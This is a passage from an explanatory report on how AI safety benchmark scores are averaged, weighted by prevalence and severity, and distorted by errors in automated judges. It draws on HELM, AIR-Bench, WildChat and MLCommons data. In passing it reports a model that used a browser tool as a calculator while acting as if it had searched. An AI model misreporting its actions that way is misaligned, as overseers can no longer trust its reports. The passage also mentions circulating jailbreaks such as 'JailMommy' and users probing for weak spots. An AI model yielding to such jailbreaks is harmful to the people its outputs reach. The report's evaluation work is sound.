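A list of benchmark scores can't collapse to zero in the same way, because each score is already an average over many prompts. HELM Safety averages five such scores for its headline figure, so its results can be used to show the effect of taking a median instead. On 3 November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, retrieved the release 1.16.0 results for six of the models it was comparing. Higher scores are safer, and the maximum is 1.

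| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | Anthropic Red Team | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

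The five benchmarks test different things. HarmBench contains requests for help with harmful acts, such as making chemical weapons or spreading misinformation, and Kaiyom and colleagues describe it as the hardest of the five. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 short, plainly dangerous requests. BBQ uses multiple-choice questions to test whether the model relies on social stereotypes. Anthropic Red Team uses prompts that people wrote while trying to make a model misbehave. XSTest mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, so it also penalises needless refusals.

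HarmBench scores run from 0.40 to 0.98, while every score on the other four benchmarks is at least 0.92. The next table shows each model's five scores averaged in different ways. The trimmed mean drops the best and worst scores (20% at each end) and averages the remaining three.

| Model | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
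| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Grok-4 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The means match the published ones and range from 0.84 to 0.98, while the medians range only from 0.94 to 0.98. Grok-4's scores in order are 0.40, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.97, so its median is 0.94. The 0.40, from HarmBench, affects the median only by being below the middle score. The trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest scores and averages the other three, which also gives 0.94.

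Switching to medians would mainly shrink the differences between these models. It would create two ties but would not reverse the order of any two models. GPT-5 leads Grok-4 by 0.58 on HarmBench, by 0.14 on the mean and by 0.04 on the median. About four fifths of the gap in means comes from HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by 0.27 on HarmBench but by only 0.01 on the median, and that 0.01 could be mostly rounding because the Future of Life Institute's table gives scores to two decimal places.

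The order stays the same partly by chance, because Grok-4 also has the lowest scores on two of the other benchmarks. Suppose GPT-5's HarmBench score fell from 0.98 to 0.40 while its other scores stayed the same. Its mean would fall to 0.87, but its median would fall only to 0.97, and it would still rank above DeepSeek R1 and Grok-4.

With a median, Grok-4's developer, xAI, would also get little credit for fixing the problem. If xAI raised the model's HarmBench score from 0.40 to 0.92, the mean would rise from 0.84 to 0.94, but the median and the trimmed mean would both stay at 0.94.

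A reader who sees only the mean of 0.84 can't tell whether Grok-4 is moderately weak on all five benchmarks or very weak on one. A model scoring 0.84 on every benchmark would have the same mean, but its median of 0.84 would look much worse than Grok-4's 0.94. The mean at least changes when the HarmBench score does, but neither the mean nor the median can replace the five scores.

The six models all date from 2025, and this section uses the figures to compare summaries, not to rank current systems. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page lists 81 models in the later release 1.17.0 and marks the benchmark as saturated, which usually means that leading models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them well. As more models reach that point, the gap between their mean and median scores will shrink.

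Newer safety reports can still have one score far below the rest. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers GPT-5.2 and six other models that handle text, images or both. The project's web page, XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, gives macro-average safe rates, in which each benchmark counts equally, of 91.59% for GPT-5.2 and 88.06% for Gemini 3 Pro. On the same page, Qwen3-VL scored only 45% on BBQ, the stereotype test, although most models did well on tests of refusing harmful requests. In the HELM results, BBQ was one of the easy benchmarks, with no score below 0.93. Testers therefore can't decide in advance to watch only HarmBench and summarise the other scores with a median.

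### Geometric and harmonic means

Two other averages give more weight to low scores instead of less. The geometric mean multiplies the scores together and takes the nth root. The harmonic mean divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals:

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

harmonic mean = n ÷ (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

Grok-4's five scores multiply to 0.322, so their geometric mean is the fifth root of that, 0.80. Their reciprocals add up to 6.72, so their harmonic mean is 5 ÷ 6.72, or 0.74. HarmBench accounts for 2.5 of that 6.72, more than twice as much as any other benchmark. Raising the HarmBench score from 0.40 to 0.50 would add 0.02 to the ordinary mean, about 0.04 to the geometric mean and 0.06 to the harmonic mean.

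The geometric mean suits quantities that multiply. *KernelGenBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models write fast code for computer chips, uses it to average speed-ups. If one program runs twice as fast as before and another half as fast, the geometric mean is 1, or no overall change, while the ordinary mean is a misleading 1.25. HELM's scores aren't ratios like these, so choosing a geometric mean for them is a judgement that good results on four benchmarks should not fully make up for a bad result on the fifth.

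Lim and colleagues chose the harmonic mean for Atari for much the same reason. They compare one agent that scores 0.1 and 11 on two games with another that scores 0.2 and 10. The first has the higher ordinary mean, 5.55 against 5.1. The second is twice as good on the game that both play badly and only about 9% worse on the other, and its harmonic mean is 0.39 against 0.20. Whether the second agent is better depends on whether doubling a tiny score is worth as much as the researchers think. Their own new agent, JEDI, leads on their harmonic summary but has a lower ordinary mean than DIAMOND (1.36 against 1.46), so the choice of summary affects how it ranks.

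Agents score 0 on games such as Freeway, and a single zero makes the harmonic mean of all 26 games zero, regardless of the other 25 scores. Lim and colleagues avoid this by taking the ordinary mean within each group of 13 games and then the harmonic mean of the two results. However, the final score then depends on how the games are grouped. Similarly, if Grok-4's HarmBench score formed one group and the other four benchmarks, which average 0.95, formed a second, the harmonic mean would be 0.56, compared with 0.74 without grouping.

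A tester also has to check whether higher scores mean safer or more harmful, because the geometric and harmonic means both emphasise low numbers. Subtracting Grok-4's scores from 1 gives harm scores of 0.60, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03, where lower is better. Their ordinary mean is 0.16, but their geometric mean is 0.08 and their harmonic mean is 0.06, so the formulas that made the model look worse on the original scale make it look better on this one. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have perfect scores on SimpleSafetyTests, which become 0 on the reversed scale. Both models' geometric and harmonic means would then be 0, however badly they did on the other four benchmarks.

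### Prompts, runs, categories and benchmarks

HELM computes its headline figure by averaging in several steps, first over the responses in each benchmark and then over the benchmarks. A tester could take a median instead at any of these steps, and the choice of step determines which failures no longer affect the figure.

Suppose a test has five categories of 200 prompts each, and the tester runs every prompt 10 times. A model gives 4,000 unsafe responses out of 10,000, a violation rate of 40%. The table shows three ways those failures could be spread. In each column, the tester takes a median at one level and means at the other two.

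| Where the unsafe responses fall | Median over runs | Median over prompts | Median over categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of the 10 runs of every prompt | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| All runs of 80 prompts in each category | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| All runs of all prompts in two categories | 40% | 40% | 0% |

A median over runs hides failures that occur by chance on a minority of attempts, and a median over prompts or categories hides failures confined to a minority of them.

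Some of these losses are easier for a reader to undo than others. A tester who takes the median over categories can still publish the five category rates, and readers can see that two of them are 100%. Readers can check HELM's benchmark scores in the same way. But if the tester takes a median over runs, the first model in the table has a rate of 0% for every prompt and therefore for every category, so no breakdown of those figures would reveal the failures.

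A median over runs is also the hardest to justify when the concern is misuse, because a user can ask again. If a prompt draws an unsafe response on 4 attempts in 10, the median over runs would record it as safe, but a user who tries five times has a 92% chance of getting at least one unsafe response, assuming the attempts are independent.

A median over prompts can exaggerate differences between models as well as hide them. Suppose every HarmBench response scored either 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a mean of 0.65, would have a median of 1, and DeepSeek R1, with a mean of 0.47, would have a median of 0. A difference of 0.18 in the share of safe responses would become a difference of 1, the largest the scale allows. But Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* and *Anthropic Red Team* pages record intermediate ratings, so medians on those two benchmarks could also fall between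 0 and 1.

At the level of whole benchmarks, the median depends heavily on which tests the designers included. Grok-4 does badly on one of HELM Safety's benchmarks and well on the other four, so its median is 0.94. AIR-Bench, another Stanford test, groups its prompts by the risks that companies and governments name in their policies and laws. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) gives Grok-4 scores of 0.30 for system and operational risks, 0.51 for content safety, 0.32 for societal risks and 0.49 for legal and rights-related risks. The mean and the median are both about 0.40, because the model is weak in all four categories.

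Rankings can shift in the same way. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compared reinforcement-learning algorithms on many datasets and rebuilt the ranking from subsets of 15. The top three algorithms changed depending on the subset, even though the study used interquartile means and optimality gaps to limit the effect of extreme scores.

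## How far do the mix of prompts and the severity scale decide the average?

A safety test's designers choose how many prompts of each kind it contains and how many points each level of harm is worth. Either choice can change a model's average, and even its rank, when the model's behaviour stays the same.

### The mean as a weighted sum

When a test has K strata, its overall mean is

mean = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_K m_K

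where m is the mean score in a stratum, w is the stratum's weight, and the weights add up to 1. In a plain average, the weight is the stratum's share of the test prompts. Whoever chooses the mix of prompts therefore chooses the weights.

Suppose a model fails on 0.01% of ordinary prompts and 40% of extreme ones. If extreme prompts make up 20% of the test, the overall failure rate is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 0.01%, or 8.0%. If only one prompt in 10,000 is extreme in real use, the rate there is 0.0001 × 40% + 0.9999 × 0.01%, or 0.014%. A billion queries would then produce about 140,000 failures, 40,000 on extreme prompts and 100,000 on ordinary ones. Extreme prompts therefore cause nearly all the failures on the test but less than a third of those in real use.

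The mix of prompts can also determine which of two models looks safer. Suppose a second model fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 10% of extreme ones.

| | Test, 20% extreme | Real use, 0.01% extreme | Failures per billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 8.0% | 0.014% | 140,000 |
| Second model | 2.1% | 0.101% | 1,010,000 |

The second model looks almost four times safer on the test but would fail about seven times as often in real use. The two models tie when about 0.3% of prompts are extreme.

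A mean recalculated for a new mix may be very imprecise. If the weights are known exactly and the prompts in each stratum are a random sample, the standard error is

standard error = √(w₁²s₁²/n₁ + … + w_K²s_K²/n_K)

where s is the standard deviation of the scores in a stratum and n is the number of prompts in it. For yes/no scores with failure rate p, s² is p(1 − p).

With 200 extreme and 800 ordinary prompts, the first model's 8.0% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, which is precise enough for most purposes. The recalculated 0.014% has a standard error of 0.035 percentage points, two and a half times the estimate, because the ordinary prompts now have almost all the weight. There is a 92% chance that none of the 800 ordinary prompts produces a failure, in which case the tester would estimate about 0.004%, less than a third of the true rate.

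Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the estimate would take roughly 500,000 ordinary prompts. For a fixed total, the estimate is most precise when each stratum gets prompts in proportion to w × s. Here, that would make about one prompt in 205 extreme. A test with 20% extreme prompts is good for finding failures but poor for estimating how often users will encounter them.

### Weighting by real-world prevalence

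Prevalence weighting sets each stratum's weight to how often that kind of prompt occurs in real use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, recommend a version of it after reviewing 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 166 of them (79%) use the proportion of passes or failures as their main or only measure. Such a rate treats a 1% failure rate on a rare kind of request the same as a 1% failure rate on a common one. They propose to calculate, for each category:

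calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rates come from *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) and its public leaderboard, where a higher rate is safer. The prevalences come from *WildChat* (2024), a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, the calculation gives:

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Calibrated frequency |
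|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.14% | 0.007% |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 5.93% | 1.15% |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.79% | 0.12% |

The refusal rates for sexual content and violence are similar, but the calibrated frequency is nearly ten times higher for sexual content, mostly because users ask for it 7.5 times as often. These figures are from the paper's appendix. A shorter table in the main text gives each of these two categories the other's refusal rate and calibrated frequency, so those rows don't follow from the formula. Recalculating the frequencies from that table's refusal rates gives 0.15% for violence and 0.90% for sexual content, which are also wrong.

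Yu and colleagues' method preserves the ranking of models within a category, because it multiplies every model's failure rate there by the same number. The ranking on a total can change, although they write that the method preserves rankings. In their data, Claude 3 Opus refuses more often than Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, in every category except sexual content, and its plain average over the four categories is higher, at 0.851 against 0.829. But Opus refuses only 68.8% of sexual requests, compared with Llama's 80.2%, and sexual content accounts for 86% of the combined prevalence. Llama therefore does better when the calibrated frequencies are added up, with a total of 1.37% against 2.00% for Opus.

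The weights are only as good as the categories and usage data behind them. *AIR-Bench 2024* reports that models refuse requests about cutting less often than requests about suicide or eating disorders, although all three belong to one category. A single weight for that category assumes that the test mixes the three as real users do. The usage data are a bigger problem. According to OpenAI, WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the AI platform Hugging Face. Their conversations had higher toxicity rates than those in the five other data sets that WildChat's creators checked. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the sampling bias and say they want to show how much prevalence matters, not to estimate risk precisely.

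Weighting by exposure can also make a safety score depend on a product's popularity. In a trial benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts with injury. But they estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm to be about 14 times higher, largely because they assumed it had a platform share of 59%, compared with 3% for Claude. Someone choosing between the two models needs the rates of inadequate responses, although a public-health official may need the harm estimate.

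### What developers have published about real use

Developers have far better usage data than outsiders, and OpenAI has started to publish some of it. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A random sample of 2,000 messages would therefore contain about one such message. Testers have to choose the unit as well as the weight, because the same problem can look much rarer when they count messages instead of users.

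OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports error rates on deliberately difficult prompts, built around cases that earlier models handled badly, and forecasts for ordinary ChatGPT use. OpenAI warns that the error rates on the difficult prompts "are not representative of average production traffic". For ordinary use, OpenAI expected GPT-5.6 Sol to break its harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns. Compared with GPT-5.5, it expected violations on sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns and those on mental health to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. These forecasts cover the model's own output, before other safeguards block anything.

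The forecast of 0.07% is far below Yu and colleagues' figures for sexual content, which range from about 1% to 4% for 20 older models. These figures aren't directly comparable, since the models and users differ and a model can answer many sexual requests without breaking OpenAI's policy. But the gap is a reason not to treat a calibrated frequency as a rate of actual violations.

OpenAI's forecasts need no separate weights because they use a random sample of recent conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers remove the old model's last response from each conversation, have the new model write a replacement, and use an AI grader to check it. The sample already has the mix of real use, so a plain average over it is prevalence-weighted.

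Williams and colleagues compared these forecasts with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four models. For types of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. The difficult prompts did so in only 7 of 13, which is close to chance. The sample is small, but the results suggest that an average over difficult prompts can be a poor guide even to whether ordinary use is becoming safer.

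The simulation had large errors too. For one behaviour, in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and the real rate was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though they did better where rates changed a lot.

Outside researchers can use the same method with WildChat. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to rank models with similar failure rates.

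### When users look for the weak stratum

Prevalence weighting assumes that users don't choose prompts according to where the model is weak, but people who want help with something harmful do. They can try different topics, languages and cover stories until one works, so the relevant figure for them in the first example is 40%, not 0.014%.

Users also share prompts that work. *WildChat* reports how often jailbreak prompts that had circulated online drew toxic responses in its logs. The most successful, "JailMommy", did so 71% of the time. Yu and colleagues estimate from the same data that well-known jailbreaks appear in about 1% of queries.

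Suppose a new jailbreak spreads and extreme prompts rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The first model's failures would rise from 140,000 to about 500,000 per billion queries, although the model had not changed. The second model's would rise from about 1.01 million to 1.1 million. A company that had chosen the first model for its low prevalence-weighted rate would lose much of that advantage.

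Even without an attack, the prevalence of a rare kind of prompt is hard to estimate, and any error in the estimate directly affects the result. If the share of extreme prompts could be anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the first model could fail on between 4,000 and 400,000 of them per billion queries. The standard error given earlier leaves out this uncertainty because it treats the weights as known.

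Ordinary use also changes. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more during the life of one model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI's updates to its system may partly explain this. They also expect more capable models to attract new uses that old conversations don't represent.

Very rare failures may not appear in a representative sample. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of turning up in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it, in effect collecting a test-like mix and weighting the results to match real use. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI still concentrates its tests of responses to teenagers on hard cases and rare risks, and says that the results don't estimate how often such failures occur in typical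 use.

### How many points a catastrophe is worth

The severity scale is a second set of weights. A yes/no verdict scores every failure as 1 and everything else as 0, so the definition of failure determines which responses count. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compared models under several definitions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of responses. Google's Gemma produced almost none, but failed to refuse 14.1% of the time. The ratio between their failure rates therefore depended on whether the definition included gibberish, non-refusals or both. A forecast of incidents made by multiplying each rate by a billion queries would depend on the same choice.

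Graded scales can separate minor failures from serious ones, but only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed have levels of severity. Of those, 14 have a principled justification for the levels, such as earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. The others rely on their designers' judgement or on labels from an AI model, or have no stated justification. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and regard their counts as indicative, but a modest number of coding errors would not change the overall finding.

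A scale with a maximum score can make a mean underweight catastrophes. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, a judge gives 40 to a response that helps someone cheat one person out of some money, and 100 to one that gives real help with an attack on a city. On the same number of prompts, one model produces ten of the first kind and another produces three of the second. Their totals are 400 and 300, so the second model has the lower, and so better, mean. Few people would agree that helping with three such attacks is less bad than helping with ten small frauds, but the judge can't give any response more than 100.

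Ordinal scales have a similar problem because they rank responses by severity without measuring how much worse each level is than the one before. Averaging levels 1, 2 and 3 assumes equal steps between them. With equal steps, the seven high-severity responses in Hu and colleagues' data contributed 11% of the points. If the levels were worth 1, 10 and 100, those seven responses would contribute 59%.

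For their mental-health benchmark, Yu and colleagues asked experts to convert four clinical levels into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. One failure at the top level therefore counts as much as ten equally large failures at the level weighted 0.1. If the weights rose in equal steps, it would count as much as three.

Money has no fixed maximum, so Yu and colleagues also tried measuring severity in dollars. They estimated what a medium-sized platform might pay each year because its model reproduced copyrighted text:

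| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Failure rate on copyright jailbreaks | 0.6% |
| Share of queries that are jailbreaks | 1% |
| Share of infringements that reach court | 0.2% |
| Queries per year | 3.65 million |
| Damages per case | $31,591 |

Multiplying the factors gives about $14,000, which the paper rounds to the order of $10,000. The damages figure is a geometric mean, calculated by averaging the logarithms of 202 court awards, so it describes a typical award. Estimating an expected total requires the ordinary mean. If the awards followed a log-normal distribution (their logarithms form a bell curve) with the spread the paper reports, the mean award would be about $400,000 and the annual cost about $180,000. A few very large awards would account for most of the difference.

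### Does the ranking survive other severity weights?

There is no agreed figure for how much worse a catastrophe is than a minor harm, but testers can check whether a comparison between two models depends on it. They count each model's responses at or above each level of severity. If one model has no more than the other at any level, and fewer at some level, it has the lower total under any weights that rise with severity. If each model has fewer at some levels, the choice of weights can decide which model has the lower total.

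Suppose two models each answer 1,000 prompts:

| | Low | Medium | High | Total with weights 1, 2, 3 | Total with weights 1, 10, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 60 | 20 | 2 | 106 | 460 |
| Model D | 30 | 12 | 6 | 72 | 750 |

D has fewer harmful responses than C overall (48 against 82) and fewer at medium or above (18 against 22), but more at the high level (6 against 2). If a low response counts for 1 and a medium response for 2, D has the lower total only when a high response counts for less than 11.5. If a medium response counts for 10 instead, that limit rises to 27.5. A reader who thinks one high response is as bad as a hundred low ones should prefer C in either case.

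The same calculation works for strata. The first model in this section has 100,000 ordinary and 40,000 extreme failures per billion queries, while the second has about a million ordinary and 10,000 extreme ones. The second model does less total harm if an extreme failure is more than about 30 times as bad as an ordinary one. Claude 3 Opus moves back ahead of Llama 3 8B if a failure on self-harm, hate or violence is more than about 15 times as bad as one on sexual content. Many readers would accept that ratio for violent extremism, so the comparison shouldn't rest on prevalence weighting alone.

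A team can also report frequency and severity separately, as *When and How Severely* (2026) does for AI driving models. On frequency alone, scenes with stop signals would look safer than lane keeping, because it took stronger disturbances to push the models' planned path past an error limit. But 11.8% of the failures at stop signals fell into the two most severe bands, compared with 2.9% in lane keeping.

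How much severity weights can change an average depends on how far apart they are. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested AI systems that answer questions about building rules, and weighted errors 3 for life safety, 2 for compliance and 1 for general matters. The weights changed the error rate by about 4%. Errors leaned slightly towards the life-safety questions, but in 87 of 95 runs the difference was within the margin of uncertainty. With these weights, the rate could have changed by at most about 17%, whatever the pattern of errors. The small change is good evidence that a ratio of 3 to 1 makes little difference to these systems' scores, but it doesn't show what would happen if a life-safety error counted a hundred times as much as a general one.

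## Are the extreme scores real failures or measurement errors?

Trimming makes most sense when the extreme scores are mistakes, as they were in Tukey's contaminated samples. In a safety test, the judge can label a safe response unsafe, or the prompt may be ambiguous or incomplete. Both problems are common enough to matter. But judges also label unsafe responses safe, and trimming can't correct those errors because the responses get ordinary scores.

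### An audit of an automated judge

Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, checked the judge in an early trial version of the benchmark, LlamaGuard, a safety filter built on Meta's Llama 2 model. They sent 43,090 prompts to each of 13 models, and LlamaGuard flagged 27,045 of the 560,170 responses (4.8%) as unsafe. Three trained annotators then labelled 660 flagged and 660 unflagged responses, and each response got the label most of them chose.

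| Judge's verdict | Responses checked | Unsafe, according to people | Safe, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 660 | 358 (54%) | 302 (46%) |
| Not flagged | 660 | 88 (13%) | 572 (87%) |

The judge misclassified 46% of the flagged responses and 13% of the unflagged ones, but the full test had almost 20 times as many unflagged responses. If the same percentages applied to all of them, the judge would have missed far more unsafe responses (about 71,100, or 13% of 533,125) than it wrongly flagged safe ones (about 12,400, or 46% of 27,045). The true violation rate would be about 15%, three times the reported rate. The judge's overall accuracy would be 85%, but a judge that never flagged anything would score almost the same.

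These totals are only illustrative because the audit sample was stratified, not representative. Vidgen and colleagues took at most ten flagged responses from each combination of model and hazard category, then matched them with unflagged ones. This covered more models and hazards but gave small categories too much weight. Hate prompts made up 63% of the test but only 20% of the flagged sample. Still, if the estimate of false flags is roughly right, misses would outnumber false flags if more than about 2.3% of the unflagged responses were unsafe.

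### Correcting an observed rate

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. They describe the test by its sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. For a safety judge, sensitivity is the share of unsafe responses it flags and specificity is the share of safe responses it passes. If π is the true violation rate:

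observed rate = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for π gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen (1978) published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model gives 10,000 responses, of which 100 are unsafe, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 90 of the unsafe responses and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. The observed rate is 5.85%, almost six times the true rate of 1%, and only 15% of the flags are correct. The correction recovers the true rate:

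(0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 ÷ 0.85 = 0.01

*Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real data. On a set of harmless prompts, automated judges flagged 352 of 1,435 responses as harmful, while people found only 45 harmful. Based on the judges' error rates, about 26 of their flags were correct, and they missed the other 19 harmful responses.

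When failures are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the tester in the example assumed a specificity of 96% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would be 2.2%. At 94% it would be −0.2%, which is impossible. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

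*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that includes this uncertainty. In the example, if people had labelled 500 safe and 100 unsafe responses to measure the judge's accuracy, the corrected rate of 1% would have a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. If they had instead labelled 600 random responses from the test and used only those labels, the standard error would be about 0.4 points. Lee and colleagues also work out when a corrected judge is more precise than human labelling alone. If the true rate is 1% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both would have to be above about 99%. A corrected judge has the greatest advantage when the true rate is near 50%, which is unusual for safety failures.

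The correction can't help if the judge flags nothing, because when the observed rate is zero, the corrected rate can't be above zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), an audit of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which people confirmed 23 defects and the automated judge found none.

Testers can also get the sensitivity wrong if they ignore how they chose the audit sample. In the MLCommons audit, the judge had flagged 358 of the 446 responses that annotators called unsafe, a sensitivity of 80% within the sample. But the sample had equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, while the full test had far more unflagged ones. Weighting the sample to match the full test lowers the estimate to about 17%.

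### Judge errors in 2025 and 2026

Newer judges still make many errors. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) used several AI models together as a judge. On 859 human-labelled responses to jailbreak attempts, the judge passed 16.4% of the violating responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. MLCommons had tuned it to miss few violations, which tends to produce more false flags. Responses to jailbreak attempts are also harder to judge than answers to plain requests.

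These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of violating ones must flag at least 37.9% of any large set, but this judge flagged only 11.08% of responses to plain prompts and 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks. Correcting for those error rates would give violation rates of −59% and −42%. According to Ausvet's online calculator *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, a negative result is inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. The 859 responses probably included more borderline cases than the full benchmark. Maple and colleagues caution against treating their unsafe-response rates as precise estimates.

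Another audit found many false flags. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged during jailbreak attempts, and rated only 1,437 (about 22%) as harmful. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but it also reports that counts fell as harm ratings rose, which supports the 22% figure.

Other judges mostly err in the opposite direction, by missing real failures. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false flags by as much as 20 to 1. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), experts checked 270 responses and found that the judge had missed subtle harms in 26 and wrongly flagged about 10. The paper therefore treats its published failure rates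 as lower bounds.

Some judges agree closely with people. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports agreement of 0.86 on unsafe compliance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though from only 185 responses. Reliability also depends on the subject matter. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

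A tester therefore can't safely reuse a judge's error rates from another test, or even from another model on the same test. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured judge accuracy as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Fiedler found that applying the same correction to both models can make the worse one look better, with a confidence interval that seems to rule out the true ranking. Checking for this requires human labels for each model, which removes much of the saving from using an automated judge.

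### Faulty prompts and grading rules

A judge can follow its instructions correctly and still produce a misleading score if the prompt or the grading rule is faulty. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for such faults in nine benchmarks, including AIR-Bench, the safety test used for the refusal rates in the previous section. They ranked questions by how unusual the models' answer patterns were, and experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious in each benchmark. In the worst benchmark, 84% of those 50 had real flaws, but the share among all its questions would be much lower because these were the most suspicious ones.

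One faulty AIR-Bench prompt asked for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", using the slang word for a woman, to test whether models would produce an ethnic stereotype. Some models wrote about an actual bird, which made their scores look safer, so discarding high harm scores would not have removed the error. Truong and colleagues also found prompts that had been cut short, and grading instructions that were lenient on some topics and strict on others.

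Many of the faults were in the grading. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". The researchers judged about 30 of its first 100 questions invalid, almost all because of grading. An earlier revision of GSM8K had moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. Stanford University's *Researchers work to squash ‘fantastic bugs’ hidden in AI benchmarks* says as many as one in twenty benchmarks are invalid, but the paper's 5% figure refers to questions in GSM8K.

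The search method relies on the assumption that models with better overall scores also tend to do better on each question. A faulty safety prompt and a valuable one that exposes a real weakness in otherwise safe models could both break this pattern and look equally suspicious. The experts therefore had to read the questions before deciding which to reject.

### Trim, correct or re-check?

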